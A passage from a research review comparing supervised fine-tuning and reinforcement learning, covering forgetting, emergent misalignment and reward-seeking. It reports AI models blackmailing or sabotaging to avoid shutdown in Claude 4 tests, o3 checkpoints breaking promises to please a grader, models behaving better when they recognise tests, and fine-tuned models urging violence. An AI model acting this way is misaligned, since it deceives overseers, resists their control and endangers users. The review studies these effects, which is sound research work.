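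Other results also got worse. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card, OpenAI's safety report on the two models. During development, the models became easier to persuade to answer dangerous requests, and OpenAI partly solved the problem by adjusting what they would refuse. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested.

This last change makes the others harder to interpret. A model that recognises a test may behave better there than in ordinary use, so a drop in improper actions in a simulation could partly reflect the model's improved ability to recognise simulations. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores on most alignment tests may mean OpenAI is losing ground, since the tests become more misleading as models improve. That is possible, but showing it would require evidence from ordinary use. OpenAI's *How we measure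 alignment* (2026) describes monitoring during training and deployment as well as fixed tests, and acknowledges that each method has gaps.

Training against improper actions might have caused the omissions by making the models less likely to report that something had stopped them, or an unrelated change might be responsible. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a controlled comparison, because even accurate scores for the two versions would not show what caused the omissions.

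## Supervised fine-tuning against reinforcement learning

Harmon and colleagues saw little difference in forgetting between released SFT and RL models. Other researchers have compared the methods more directly by training copies of the same model with either SFT or RL on the same prompts. In most of these comparisons, RL harmed the model's other abilities less, and there are several competing explanations for this.

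### The two objectives

Let π(y|x) be the probability that a model gives answer y to prompt x. SFT minimises

−E[log π(y|x)], with y taken from a fixed set of example answers,

where E stands for the average over prompts and answers. RL minimises

−E[A(x, y) · log π(y|x)], with y sampled from the model itself.

The advantage, A(x, y), is the answer's reward relative to those of other answers to the same prompt. RL differs from SFT in where the answers come from and in using bad answers, which have a negative advantage, as examples of what to avoid.

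Suppose a question has two correct answers, and the model gives one a probability of 0.4 and the other 0.1. If the SFT examples always use the rarer answer, training pushes its probability towards 1. RL rewards both answers, and in an idealised case the model continues to produce the common one four times as often as the other.

| Model | Common correct answer | Rare correct answer | Wrong answers | KL divergence from the original |
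|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| After RL (idealised) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.69 |
| After SFT on the rare answer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.30 |

Both fine-tuned models are always right, but SFT has moved the model much further.

### Forgetting at equal new-task performance

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that this distance determines how much a model forgets. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion weights, on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. RL used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. The SFT answers for mathematics and chemistry came from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. They measured forgetting with six unrelated tests, including tests of common sense, programming and following instructions. They also trained OpenVLA, a robot-control model with 7 billion weights, to pick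 up a can in simulation, then tested whether it could still open and close drawers.

A training run may forget little only because it hasn't learned much of the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best retention each method achieved at the same new-task performance. For the language models, their published settings allow 80 combinations for SFT and 10 for RL, so the search should, if anything, have favoured SFT. RL still improved performance on the new task while leaving the other scores almost unchanged. SFT reached similar performance only with substantial forgetting, and in mathematics even small gains came with a sharp drop in the other scores.

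### Digits with several correct labels

Repeating RL hundreds of times on a language model would take a lot of compute, so Shenfeld and colleagues looked for the cause in a three-layer network. They first trained it on 500 pictures of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing, then fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing.

The digit task had many correct solutions because any label with the same parity as the digit counted as correct, such as 8 for a 2. One set of SFT labels used 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit. Another used 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones. RL rewarded any correct label, so the network could keep whichever correct labels it already tended to give.

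The researchers tested what best predicted forgetting, using about 500 runs per method, including checkpoints from partway through training. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that a fitted curve accounts for.

| Measure of change from the original network | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence on the new task, D(original‖fine-tuned) | 0.96 |
| KL divergence on the new task, D(fine-tuned‖original) | 0.93 |
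| Size of the change in hidden activations | 0.52–0.55 |
| Size of the change in weights | 0.34–0.58 |

SFT and RL runs fell on the same curve, so a network's outputs on digits predicted its losses on clothing whichever method had trained it. The relationship was weaker in the language models, with an R² of 0.71.

If KL divergence matters more than the training method, SFT should also limit forgetting when its labels keep the divergence small. To test this, the researchers built labels that were always correct but as close as possible to the original network's outputs. For each image, they dropped the labels with the wrong parity and kept the network's own proportions among the rest. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than RL. SFT on answers from an RL-trained model matched RL's trade-off between learning and forgetting.

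These are strong results for a small network with one old task. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they have no mechanism to explain why a shift in outputs on digits should damage clothing recognition.

### On-policy data or negative examples

RL's advantage could come from training on the model's own answers or from learning which answers to avoid. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these explanations by comparing four methods on the chemistry questions. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of RL, scores each answer against others in its group. SimPO trains the model on pairs of good and bad answers.

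| | Model's own answers | Fixed answers from other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 1–0 Reinforce | SFT |
| Correct and incorrect answers | GRPO | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce, which uses no negative examples, retained old abilities about as well as GRPO, while SimPO, which does use them, behaved like SFT. Negative examples were therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for low forgetting on this task. The two on-policy methods, 1–0 Reinforce and GRPO, also reached the same accuracy as the others with smaller KL divergences.

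A theorem gives a reason why on-policy training would stay close. Under its assumptions, RL converges to

π† = the model with the smallest D(π‖π₀) among those that are always correct,

where π₀ is the starting model. The proof treats each update as two steps. Removing the wrong answers from the model's samples gives the always-correct distribution closest to the current model, at a distance of −ln(probability of a correct answer). In the example above, that is −ln 0.5 = 0.69. Training then fits the model to those filtered answers, and the two steps repeat.

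The theorem assumes a finite set of answers, rewards of 0 or 1, and a starting model that gives every answer some probability. The network must be able to represent at least one model that is always correct. The representable models must also form an exponential family, such as a table with one adjustable score per answer, and each update must fit the filtered answers almost exactly. Shenfeld and colleagues note that neural networks don't generally form such a family. Ordinary RL also takes small gradient steps instead of fitting the filtered answers. With small steps on a table of scores, the common answer in the example would end up with a probability above 0.8. Even if that probability reached 1, the divergence would be only 0.92, far below the 2.30 for SFT on the rare answer. The bias towards nearby solutions can therefore remain when the theorem doesn't strictly apply.

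### Selective updates

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, had already reported less forgetting with RL, and explained it differently. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model for images and text, on seven sets of visual questions, one after another. With SFT, accuracy on each task ended an average of 10.4 points below its best level, compared with 2.3 points for GRPO. SFT also lowered the score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of general knowledge, from 47.5 to 30.6, while GRPO raised it to 48.3. SFT on all seven tasks at once still lowered the MMLU-Pro score to 33.2, so learning the tasks in sequence did not cause most of the drop.

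Lai and colleagues attribute RL's milder forgetting to selective updates. In GRPO, if all of the model's answers to a prompt get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes no learning signal. SFT still trains the model towards the example answer, even when the question is far beyond the model's ability. This explanation concerns which prompts change the model, although Shenfeld and colleagues describe it as one based on negative examples.

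Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, tested the idea with REINFORCE, an older form of RL that doesn't compare answers within a group. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with the change on the target task followed by the average change on other tests, in percentage points:

| Trained on | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | +25.2 / −27.8 | +17.8 / −7.7 | +18.4 / −3.4 |
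| General knowledge | +11.1 / −38.5 | +8.6 / +0.1 | +14.6 / +0.2 |
| Countdown arithmetic | +25.5 / −36.4 | +7.5 / +0.8 | +60.4 / +0.5 |

REINFORCE learned less than GRPO but also forgot little, so GRPO's way of calculating advantages can't be essential to limiting forgetting. However, like GRPO, REINFORCE with rewards of 0 and 1 learns nothing from a prompt on which every answer fails, so that part of Lai and colleagues' explanation could still be right.

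Their own results provide some evidence against it. When they removed prompts that the model couldn't solve before training, forgetting increased from 2.3 to 4.5 points. If RL was ignoring those prompts, removing them should have changed little, although some may have become solvable later. The original comparison also favoured RL because SFT used a learning rate ten times as high. On PathVQA, a set of questions about medical images, SFT finished at 62.2% and GRPO at 41.3%, so RL may have forgotten less partly because it learned less.

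### One peak or several

RL's advantage is also surprising because its objective suggests that it should forget more than SFT. SFT minimises D(target‖model), which becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability to something in the target, so the model tends to spread probability widely. RL with a KL penalty minimises D(model‖target), which mainly penalises answers that are unlikely under the target, so the model can concentrate on one kind of good answer and abandon others.

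Chen and colleagues simulated the SFT and RL objectives with bell curves on a line. One target peak represented old knowledge and the other represented the new task. They measured forgetting as lost overlap with the old peak, on a scale from 0 to 1, once overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9. When the starting model had only one peak, forgetting was 0.64 with SFT and 0.70 with RL, as the usual reasoning predicts. When it had two, RL moved the spare peak to the new task and left the old one largely intact, while forgetting with SFT was 0.12. The researchers think a language model resembles the model with two peaks because it can already give many kinds of answers. However, RL caused forgetting when the spare peak began far from the new task.

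*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) points out that the simulated SFT fitted only data from the new peak, while the RL target also included the old peak. The result may therefore depend as much on the different targets as on the direction of the KL divergence.

The experiments on real models are better evidence for on-policy data, and they complicate the KL account. In one version of SFT, the model trained on its own correct answers, all sampled before training began. Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct, trained this way on general knowledge, lost 14.0 points on other tests, compared with 11.9 for SFT on another model's answers and 0.5 for GRPO. Under the KL account it should have forgotten little, because its training answers came from the always-correct distribution closest to the original model, much like the specially built digit labels. With at most five samples per prompt, the model may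 have memorised particular answers and drifted from the distribution they came from. Sampling new answers at the start of each pass through the data removed most of the forgetting, so the answers don't have to be fresh at every step.

In the same comparison, the KL divergence was 3.0 after SFT on the model's own answers and 9.2 after SFT on another model's, but the model trained on its own answers had forgotten slightly more. Across two models, three tasks and three methods, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight line accounts for about 27% of the variation. Pooling different tasks may have weakened the correlation. After GRPO on Countdown, this Qwen model had a divergence of 34.9 but lost only 0.9 points on other tests.

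### Comparing circuits

A circuit is a set of components inside a network that together produce a behaviour. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct among its attention heads, which move information between tokens. They selected heads by testing which ones changed the model's answers to chemistry questions. The original circuit had 297 heads, about half of the model's heads. After supervised fine-tuning on science questions, the new circuit contained about 52% of the original heads, and after reinforcement learning it contained about 68%.

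The RL model also retained more of its earlier abilities, even though its outputs had moved further from the original model's in KL divergence. This counts against the idea that KL divergence fully predicts forgetting, but it doesn't directly contradict Shenfeld and colleagues, because they measured divergence on the new task and Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured it on the old ones. Rojas Nunez and colleagues also started RL from the SFT model, so they compared SFT alone with SFT followed by RL.

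The overlap figures should also be compared with chance. The SFT circuit contained 46% of all heads and the RL circuit about 51%, so random circuits of the same sizes would include, on average, those same percentages of the original circuit's heads. SFT's overlap was 6 percentage points above chance, and RL's was 17. The difference is still considerable, but it comes from one model, and the circuits were for chemistry rather than the abilities that might be forgotten.

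### Learning rate

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, more cleanly isolated the effect of which model generated the training text. They trained a small Llama model, the student, to match a larger teacher model's next-token probabilities on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems. Either the student or the teacher generated the text, and the researchers varied the learning rate and the direction of the KL divergence separately.

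The average score on seven other tests changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower learning rate, but fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at a rate five times as high. Who wrote the training text made much less difference. When training minimised D(teacher‖student), the lower rate prevented most of the forgetting without reducing accuracy on the new task.

This shows that on-policy text doesn't always prevent forgetting. But the student copied the same teacher in both cases, so its outputs may have ended up similar, in which case the KL account would also predict similar forgetting. The learning rate doesn't easily explain Shenfeld and colleagues' results either, since their RL and SFT runs used rates from the same range. Most plausibly, on-policy RL helps by reaching a nearby solution, and a high learning rate can cause damage whatever the solution. Chen and colleagues found that lowering the rate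 reduced forgetting in SFT too, but the model then failed to match its earlier accuracy on the target task, even with more training.

### When the rules change

Text written by the student did help Piskorz and colleagues' models with harder versions of the Countdown game. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, had found a much larger effect of this kind by changing a task's rules after training. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model trained on compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". The prompt stated the new rules each time.

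The researchers gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B some SFT, then continued with either more SFT or RL, using equal computing power. These are the scores under the changed rules when the tasks were presented as text:

| Task | Shared starting point | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game (games solved) | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation (correct steps) | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

The SFT model's score of 1.3% suggests that it kept giving compass directions, although it could follow the other rule before. That would be a failure to follow the prompt rather than a loss of spatial reasoning.

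The paper's title overstates the contrast, because RL needed SFT to work. Without it, the original model wrote long, unstructured answers to the card game and every RL run failed. RL also couldn't fix a model that had already received too much SFT. The choice of SFT examples may explain part of the gap, and *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the SFT data to narrow it.

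### Harder tasks and larger models

Even if reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, it may still cause some. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) suspected that earlier studies had used tasks already familiar to the models from pretraining. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B on five recent sets of visual problems, one after another, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts.

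| Method | Average just after learning each task | Average at the end |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GSPO, a related RL method | 70.1% | 55.9% |

Reinforcement learning (RL) still caused large losses, about half to two thirds the size of those from supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports little forgetting when robot-control models learned tasks in sequence with RL, but RL was one of several ingredients, and removing any one of them caused severe forgetting.

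Luo and colleagues argue that the KL divergence that matters is the one on old tasks. They prove that the average reward on an old task can change by at most

B · √(H · D / 2),

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum answer length in tokens, and D is the average KL divergence per token on the old task. With rewards from 0 to 1 and answers of up to 100 tokens, a divergence of 0.0002 per token limits the loss to 10 points. A divergence of 0.02 gives a limit of 100 points, which guarantees nothing. Divergence on the new task is a reliable substitute only if the old and new prompts are similar enough, which may be why it predicted forgetting so well in some experiments and poorly in others.

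There is little evidence on larger models. Shenfeld and colleagues found much the same trade-off for SFT at 3, 7 and 14 billion weights, but didn't repeat the RL runs at the larger sizes. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that safety and helpfulness scores fell as KL divergence grew during fine-tuning on school mathematics, and that larger models lost less. Huan and colleagues compared SFT and RL on mathematics in a model with 14 billion weights. None of these studies compares the two methods on the same data in a larger model.

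The audits include larger models, but they compare released models rather than training objectives. A released RL model has often been through SFT as well, as Instella-MoE had. Developers can also choose SFT data that suit the model or mix in general material, and either practice would narrow the gap between SFT and RL.

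## When narrow training changes behaviour broadly

Most comparisons of SFT with RL measured the skills a model lost, but fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves while leaving its skills intact. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told people to electrocute themselves, suggested violence for making quick money and argued for wiping out humanity. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published a version of their paper in January 2026.

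The researchers judged 20% of the answers to eight questions misaligned, but they had picked those questions after seeing the results, because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions they had registered in advance, the rate was 6%, which is the fairer estimate of how far the effect spreads.

### The same code with a different request

Betley and colleagues also trained control models to find out which feature of the data caused the change.

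| User's request in training | Assistant's answer in training | Misaligned answers elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding help | Flawed code, with no warning | Yes |
| Ordinary coding help | Secure code | No |
| Flawed code for a security course | The same flawed code | Largely absent |

The second row shows that fine-tuning on code isn't enough to cause the effect. The third shows that flawed code isn't enough either, because those answers contained the same code as the first set. The cause must involve how the answer relates to the request.

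One explanation is that the training data imply an intention behind the answers. A programmer who is asked for working code and supplies code with a hidden flaw is probably careless or malicious, and a model can fit such answers by writing more like that kind of person in general. The same code written for a security course would not imply this, because a helpful teacher could have written it.

The size of the updates could also have contributed. In SFT, the push on the score of the correct next token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. Suppose p averages 0.7 for flawed code that nobody asked for and 0.9 for flawed code that the user requested. The average push would then be 0.3 for the unrequested code and 0.1 for the requested code, so the security-course data would change the model less, regardless of what it implied about intent. Comparing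 the two models after they have changed by the same amount would help separate these explanations.

The security-course request may also have tied the behaviour to a context instead of preventing it. Tan and colleagues tested a related method, inoculation prompting, in which the training prompts ask for the bad behaviour. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), the method cut emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%, but targeted prompts could bring much of it back. A model that passes the usual questions may therefore still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data.

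Other researchers attribute emergent misalignment to a harmful persona and have found internal directions that correspond to it. Some instead attribute it to the training process itself. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the evidence for each account comes from different models, data and training settings, so nobody has yet tested the accounts against one another.

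### Benign data and refusals

Emergent misalignment leads a model to suggest harm to people who didn't ask for it. Weakened refusals are a different problem, in which the model helps people who ask for something harmful. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that even benign fine-tuning can weaken refusals. Rim and colleagues later found that benign fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.5% in dense models, which use all their weights for every token.

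Domingues and colleagues found almost no such harm. For 12 of their 13 harmful datasets, they trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers, and the controls' misalignment scores hardly changed. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found broad misalignment after training on the most upvoted chemistry answers from a public forum, though the most downvoted answers caused more.

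The style of the answers may explain the difference. Correct forum answers can still read very differently from a careful assistant's replies, whereas the answers in Domingues and colleagues' controls were meant to be aligned. If style is the cause, fine-tuning on harmless content could still change a model's manner or its refusals.

### How many models are affected

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and on 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion weights. Their test has 240 unfinished sentences, including one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. The version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described an armed killing. Another model scored each completion from 0 to 10, and the effect is the difference in scores between the two versions.

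They confirmed the effect in GPT-4o. Among the open models, these five had a statistically significant gap in at least one of two training runs:

| Model | Weights (billions) | Gap, first run | Gap, second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 | 1.00* |

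\* Statistically significant.

Schreiber and Goldstein count only the first two as consistent cases, or 2 of 12. That count depends heavily on the significance threshold, since a gap of 1.02 passed for Qwen3-235B and a gap of 0.99 failed for Llama. A safer conclusion is that the effect is common in the largest models they tested and unreliable in the rest.

Larger models also tended to have larger gaps, with a correlation of 0.67 across the 12 open models and GPT-4o. The correlation depends mostly on Qwen3-235B, two versions of DeepSeek-V3.1, and GPT-4o, whose size is an outside estimate. These four models, two of them closely related, are weak evidence that size itself causes the larger gaps.

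Domingues and colleagues tested eight open models with 4 to 70 billion weights and found no clear link between a model's size and how strongly it was affected. The most affected model had 14 billion weights, and the rank correlation between size and average effect, calculated from their results, is about −0.1. They didn't test very large models, so their results don't contradict the finding about those.

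Smaller models can also be affected, because the training data matter too. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, all became more misaligned on the same test. Some of that is unsurprising, since the test includes questions about people's safety. But 7 of the 12 also became less accurate on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

### Stopping early

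Schreiber and Goldstein argue that emergent misalignment comes from fine-tuning for too long. They saved checkpoints during fine-tuning runs of about 40 steps. For each of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, they looked for the last checkpoint where the model's misalignment did not differ significantly from that of the model trained on secure code. By then the models had learned, on average, 93% of the skill of writing insecure code. The figure was at least 90% in five runs, and 75% and 87% in the other two.

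The researchers had no access to GPT-4o's checkpoints, so they lowered the learning rate to 3% of the default. The gap shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56, and the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the task.

A gap can exist even when it is not significant, and not all the early checkpoints held up under adversarial prompts. The early checkpoint of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained model. The early checkpoint of DeepSeek-V3.1 did better, deteriorating only about as much as its secure-code version.

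Stopping early also failed when the training data were similar to the test data. When models were trained on medical advice, misalignment appeared after they had learned about 39% of the task, and no checkpoint reached 90% of the skill with its alignment score unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues found a more gradual pattern, with misalignment rising steadily in most runs as the training loss fell. They trained models on risky financial advice using several learning-rate schedules, looking for a way to fit the data without causing broader misalignment, but no schedule gave clearly better alignment at a similar or lower loss.

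The two findings may be compatible. A model that already writes insecure code reliably can keep raising the probability of the exact answers in its training set. Its loss then keeps falling after its measured skill levels off, and the extra training mostly adds misalignment. When the training data is advice that is harmful in itself, the model may learn the broader behaviour as it learns the task.

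### Whether one rate can describe the change

Most researchers still report one number, the share of misaligned answers to the eight questions or to an extended list of 56. To test what that number does not measure, Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned each of their eight models on each of the 13 datasets. They measured eight behaviours separately in the resulting 104 models: toxic content, hostility to humans, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, invented facts and sycophancy. For each model, they left out test items on the subject of its training data.

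They express each change as a share of the room left for the behaviour to get worse:

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

If a model answers deceptively 60% of the time before fine-tuning and 77% after, Δ is 0.17/0.40, or about 0.43. A behaviour that rises from 0% to 17% has a Δ of only 0.17, although its rate rose by the same amount. Deception had the largest Δ for nine of the 13 datasets, but it was already common before fine-tuning, at 46% to 70%, which makes its Δ larger for the same rise.

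The single rate measured the overall size of the change well, with a rank correlation of 0.84 with the average Δ, but it was a much worse measure of which behaviours had changed. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced a rate of 0.00 on the eight questions but raised discrimination by 0.18. Fine-tuning on wrong mathematics answers also produced a rate of 0.00 but raised deception by 0.31. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, the largest difference in any one behaviour was typically 0.28, four times what chance would produce.

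Many of those pairs probably consist of two zeros, since most of the models scored low. Part of the problem, then, is probably that eight questions are too few to detect small changes. But extending the list to 56 questions helped only a little, reducing the unexplained variation in behaviour from 40.5% to 35.8%.

Some of the measured changes could reflect lost ability. The most affected model, Ministral-3-14B, also lost 6.7 points on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, and a loss of knowledge will lead to more made-up facts. All eight models also gave fewer coherent answers after fine-tuning, and the researchers excluded incoherent answers from the scores. The least affected model, Qwen3.8-27B, hardly changed, perhaps because its unusual design let LoRA adjust the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers. Its result may therefore reflect the training method more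 than any resistance to misalignment.

### Good conduct that spreads

Narrow training can also improve behaviour broadly. Anthropic had found that, in fictional tests, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed someone, sabotaged a rival's research or framed a person for a crime in order to reach a goal or avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it took the harmful option.

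| Further training | Size (tokens) | Harmful option taken |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, harmful option declined | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, with ethical reasons in the answers | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 0–1% |

In the last dataset, the user has the dilemma and the model only gives advice. These examples resemble the test less than the near-copies do, but training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much of the closer data. The improvement also carried over to a separate automated audit, where the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour. Training on near-copies did not reduce misalignment in separate audits, so it can make a model look safer on the test developers are watching while leaving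 most of the problem in place.

The second and third rows resemble the security-course control. The model declined the harmful option in every example of both datasets, but the explanations it gave differed, and so did the effects on new dilemmas. In both experiments, the same action generalised differently when the surrounding text implied a different reason for it.

The improvement depended on the quality of the answers as well as their subject, ethical advice. Claude drafted each answer in the dataset and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave and why. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the rewriting, the model still took the harmful option 19% of the time. It is therefore hard to predict whether another team's advice dataset would help as much.

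They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which an AI behaves well. One model chose blackmail in 65% of tests before this training and in 19% afterwards, although the stories were not about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat, did not adequately cover acting through software tools, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In support of this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

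In a smaller Claude model, the benefit of the documents lasted through later RL on harmless behaviour. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, training on documents about misaligned AI made a model behave worse in situations like those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. On more realistic tests of chat and tool use, training on documents about aligned AI led to much the same scores as training on documents about misaligned AI. The two teams used different documents, models and later training, any of which could explain the different results.

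Kutasov and colleagues warn that their methods may become less effective as models become more capable. They also don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in RL tasks that reward cheating.

RL on good behaviour can also generalise. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI found that rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios improved results on several other alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, but found much weaker effects in other models. They suspect that their synthetic data were not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

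### Learning to please the grader

A model trained with reinforcement learning may learn to do the task well, or it may learn to work out what its grader (the program or model that scores its answers) rewards and do that. Both strategies earn the same reward as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart.

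Researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents stated that the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If both copies write code in the style the grader supposedly prefers, the model is giving the grader more weight than the users. The documents need to describe conflicting preferences because, in early trials with documents about only one party, models inferred that the others must want the same thing.

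The researchers checked the method on three models they had trained to please a known party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party each time. They then applied it to checkpoints from a capabilities-focused RL run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training.

In one test, the model had promised to be honest and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. These are the shares of runs in which it did so:

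| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference. Early in RL, the belief that the grader rewarded finishing the task roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise. Late in RL, it multiplied them by about 68:

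(0.87/0.13) / (0.09/0.91) ≈ 68.

The individual percentages are a poor guide to how often o3 would break a promise in ordinary use, because the documents drew attention to honesty and lowered the rate of broken promises in both early conditions. The gap between the two columns is more informative. The late model kept its promises when it had learned that honesty was advantageous.

The trend was similar on average for coding style, though its strength varied between tests. When Højmark and colleagues set other parties against each other, such as users against OpenAI's leadership, the gap changed comparatively little during RL. The later checkpoints were therefore not simply more responsive to documents of any kind.

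Højmark and colleagues applied their method to gpt-oss-120b, an open model, and to versions of it that others had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader was 33 percentage points for the unmodified model and 86 for the versions trained to cheat.

This result did not appear when vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL. The o3 trend comes from a single run at one company, so we can't tell from it which features of the training produced the trend.

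### How unrewarded traits spread

A trait can become more common in RL without earning any reward itself. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, if training multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight w, and z measures some trait of the answer, the average of z changes by

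Cov(w, z) / (average of w).

The covariance is positive if answers with the trait tend to get larger weights, for whatever reason.

Suppose 40% of a model's answers sound confident, and 60% of those are correct, compared with 50% of the others. Training keeps only the correct answers. The average weight is 0.54 and the covariance is 0.24 − 0.54 × 0.40 = 0.024, so the share of confident answers rises by 0.024/0.54, or 4.4 percentage points. If the two accuracy rates stayed the same on new questions, ten such rounds would bring the share to about 80%, even though training selected only for correctness. In models trained with GRPO, Soubki and colleagues found that estimates from their version of the equation closely matched the measured changes.

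The same process may have contributed to the sycophancy of OpenAI's GPT-4o update.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents another framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to support the hypothesis that more varied RL makes reward-seeking more likely. In the toy model, reward-seeking comes to dominate if the tasks are varied enough, even if it is very rare at the start. One possible reason is that more variety reduces the share of updates in which a narrow trick can earn reward. Suppose a model trains for 1,000 updates, divided equally among 10 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can earn reward in 100 updates, while the strategy of working out what the grader checks can earn it in all 1,000. With 100 kinds of task, the trick can earn reward in only 10 updates,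 while the general strategy can still earn it in all 1,000.

Kutasov and colleagues found that adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to the safety training made Claude's behaviour in the blackmail and sabotage tests improve faster, even though the tools were never useful for the task. This is compatible with the hypothesis, because variety could favour whatever strategy succeeds across the whole training mixture. In the safety training, that strategy could be declining to do harm. In RL aimed at capabilities, it could be doing the task properly or satisfying the grader, and both earn the same reward unless they conflict in some tasks.

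### When a narrow lesson spreads

The studies agree most clearly that the behaviour in the training examples doesn't determine what a model will do elsewhere, because several general rules can fit the same examples. A model trained to produce insecure code could be learning "write flawed code when someone asks for it" or "harm the user". Similarly, a model that keeps a promise in training could be learning to be honest or to obey the grader. A model is more likely to apply a narrow lesson broadly when nothing in the data ties that lesson to a particular request or setting.

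More training on the same data usually strengthened the broader change, both in SFT on harmful answers and in the o3 run. The amount of training needed ranged from a few steps, when the data were close to the tested behaviour, to a long RL run for reward-seeking. The evidence on model size is too inconsistent to treat size as a shared condition.

To check which rule a model has learned, developers need prompts on which the possible rules lead to different answers. Højmark and colleagues created such prompts by changing what the model believed about its grader. An equivalent test for emergent misalignment would use both unrelated questions and prompts that resemble the training data, since a model can pass on the unrelated questions but fail on prompts like those it was trained on.

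## What changes inside the network

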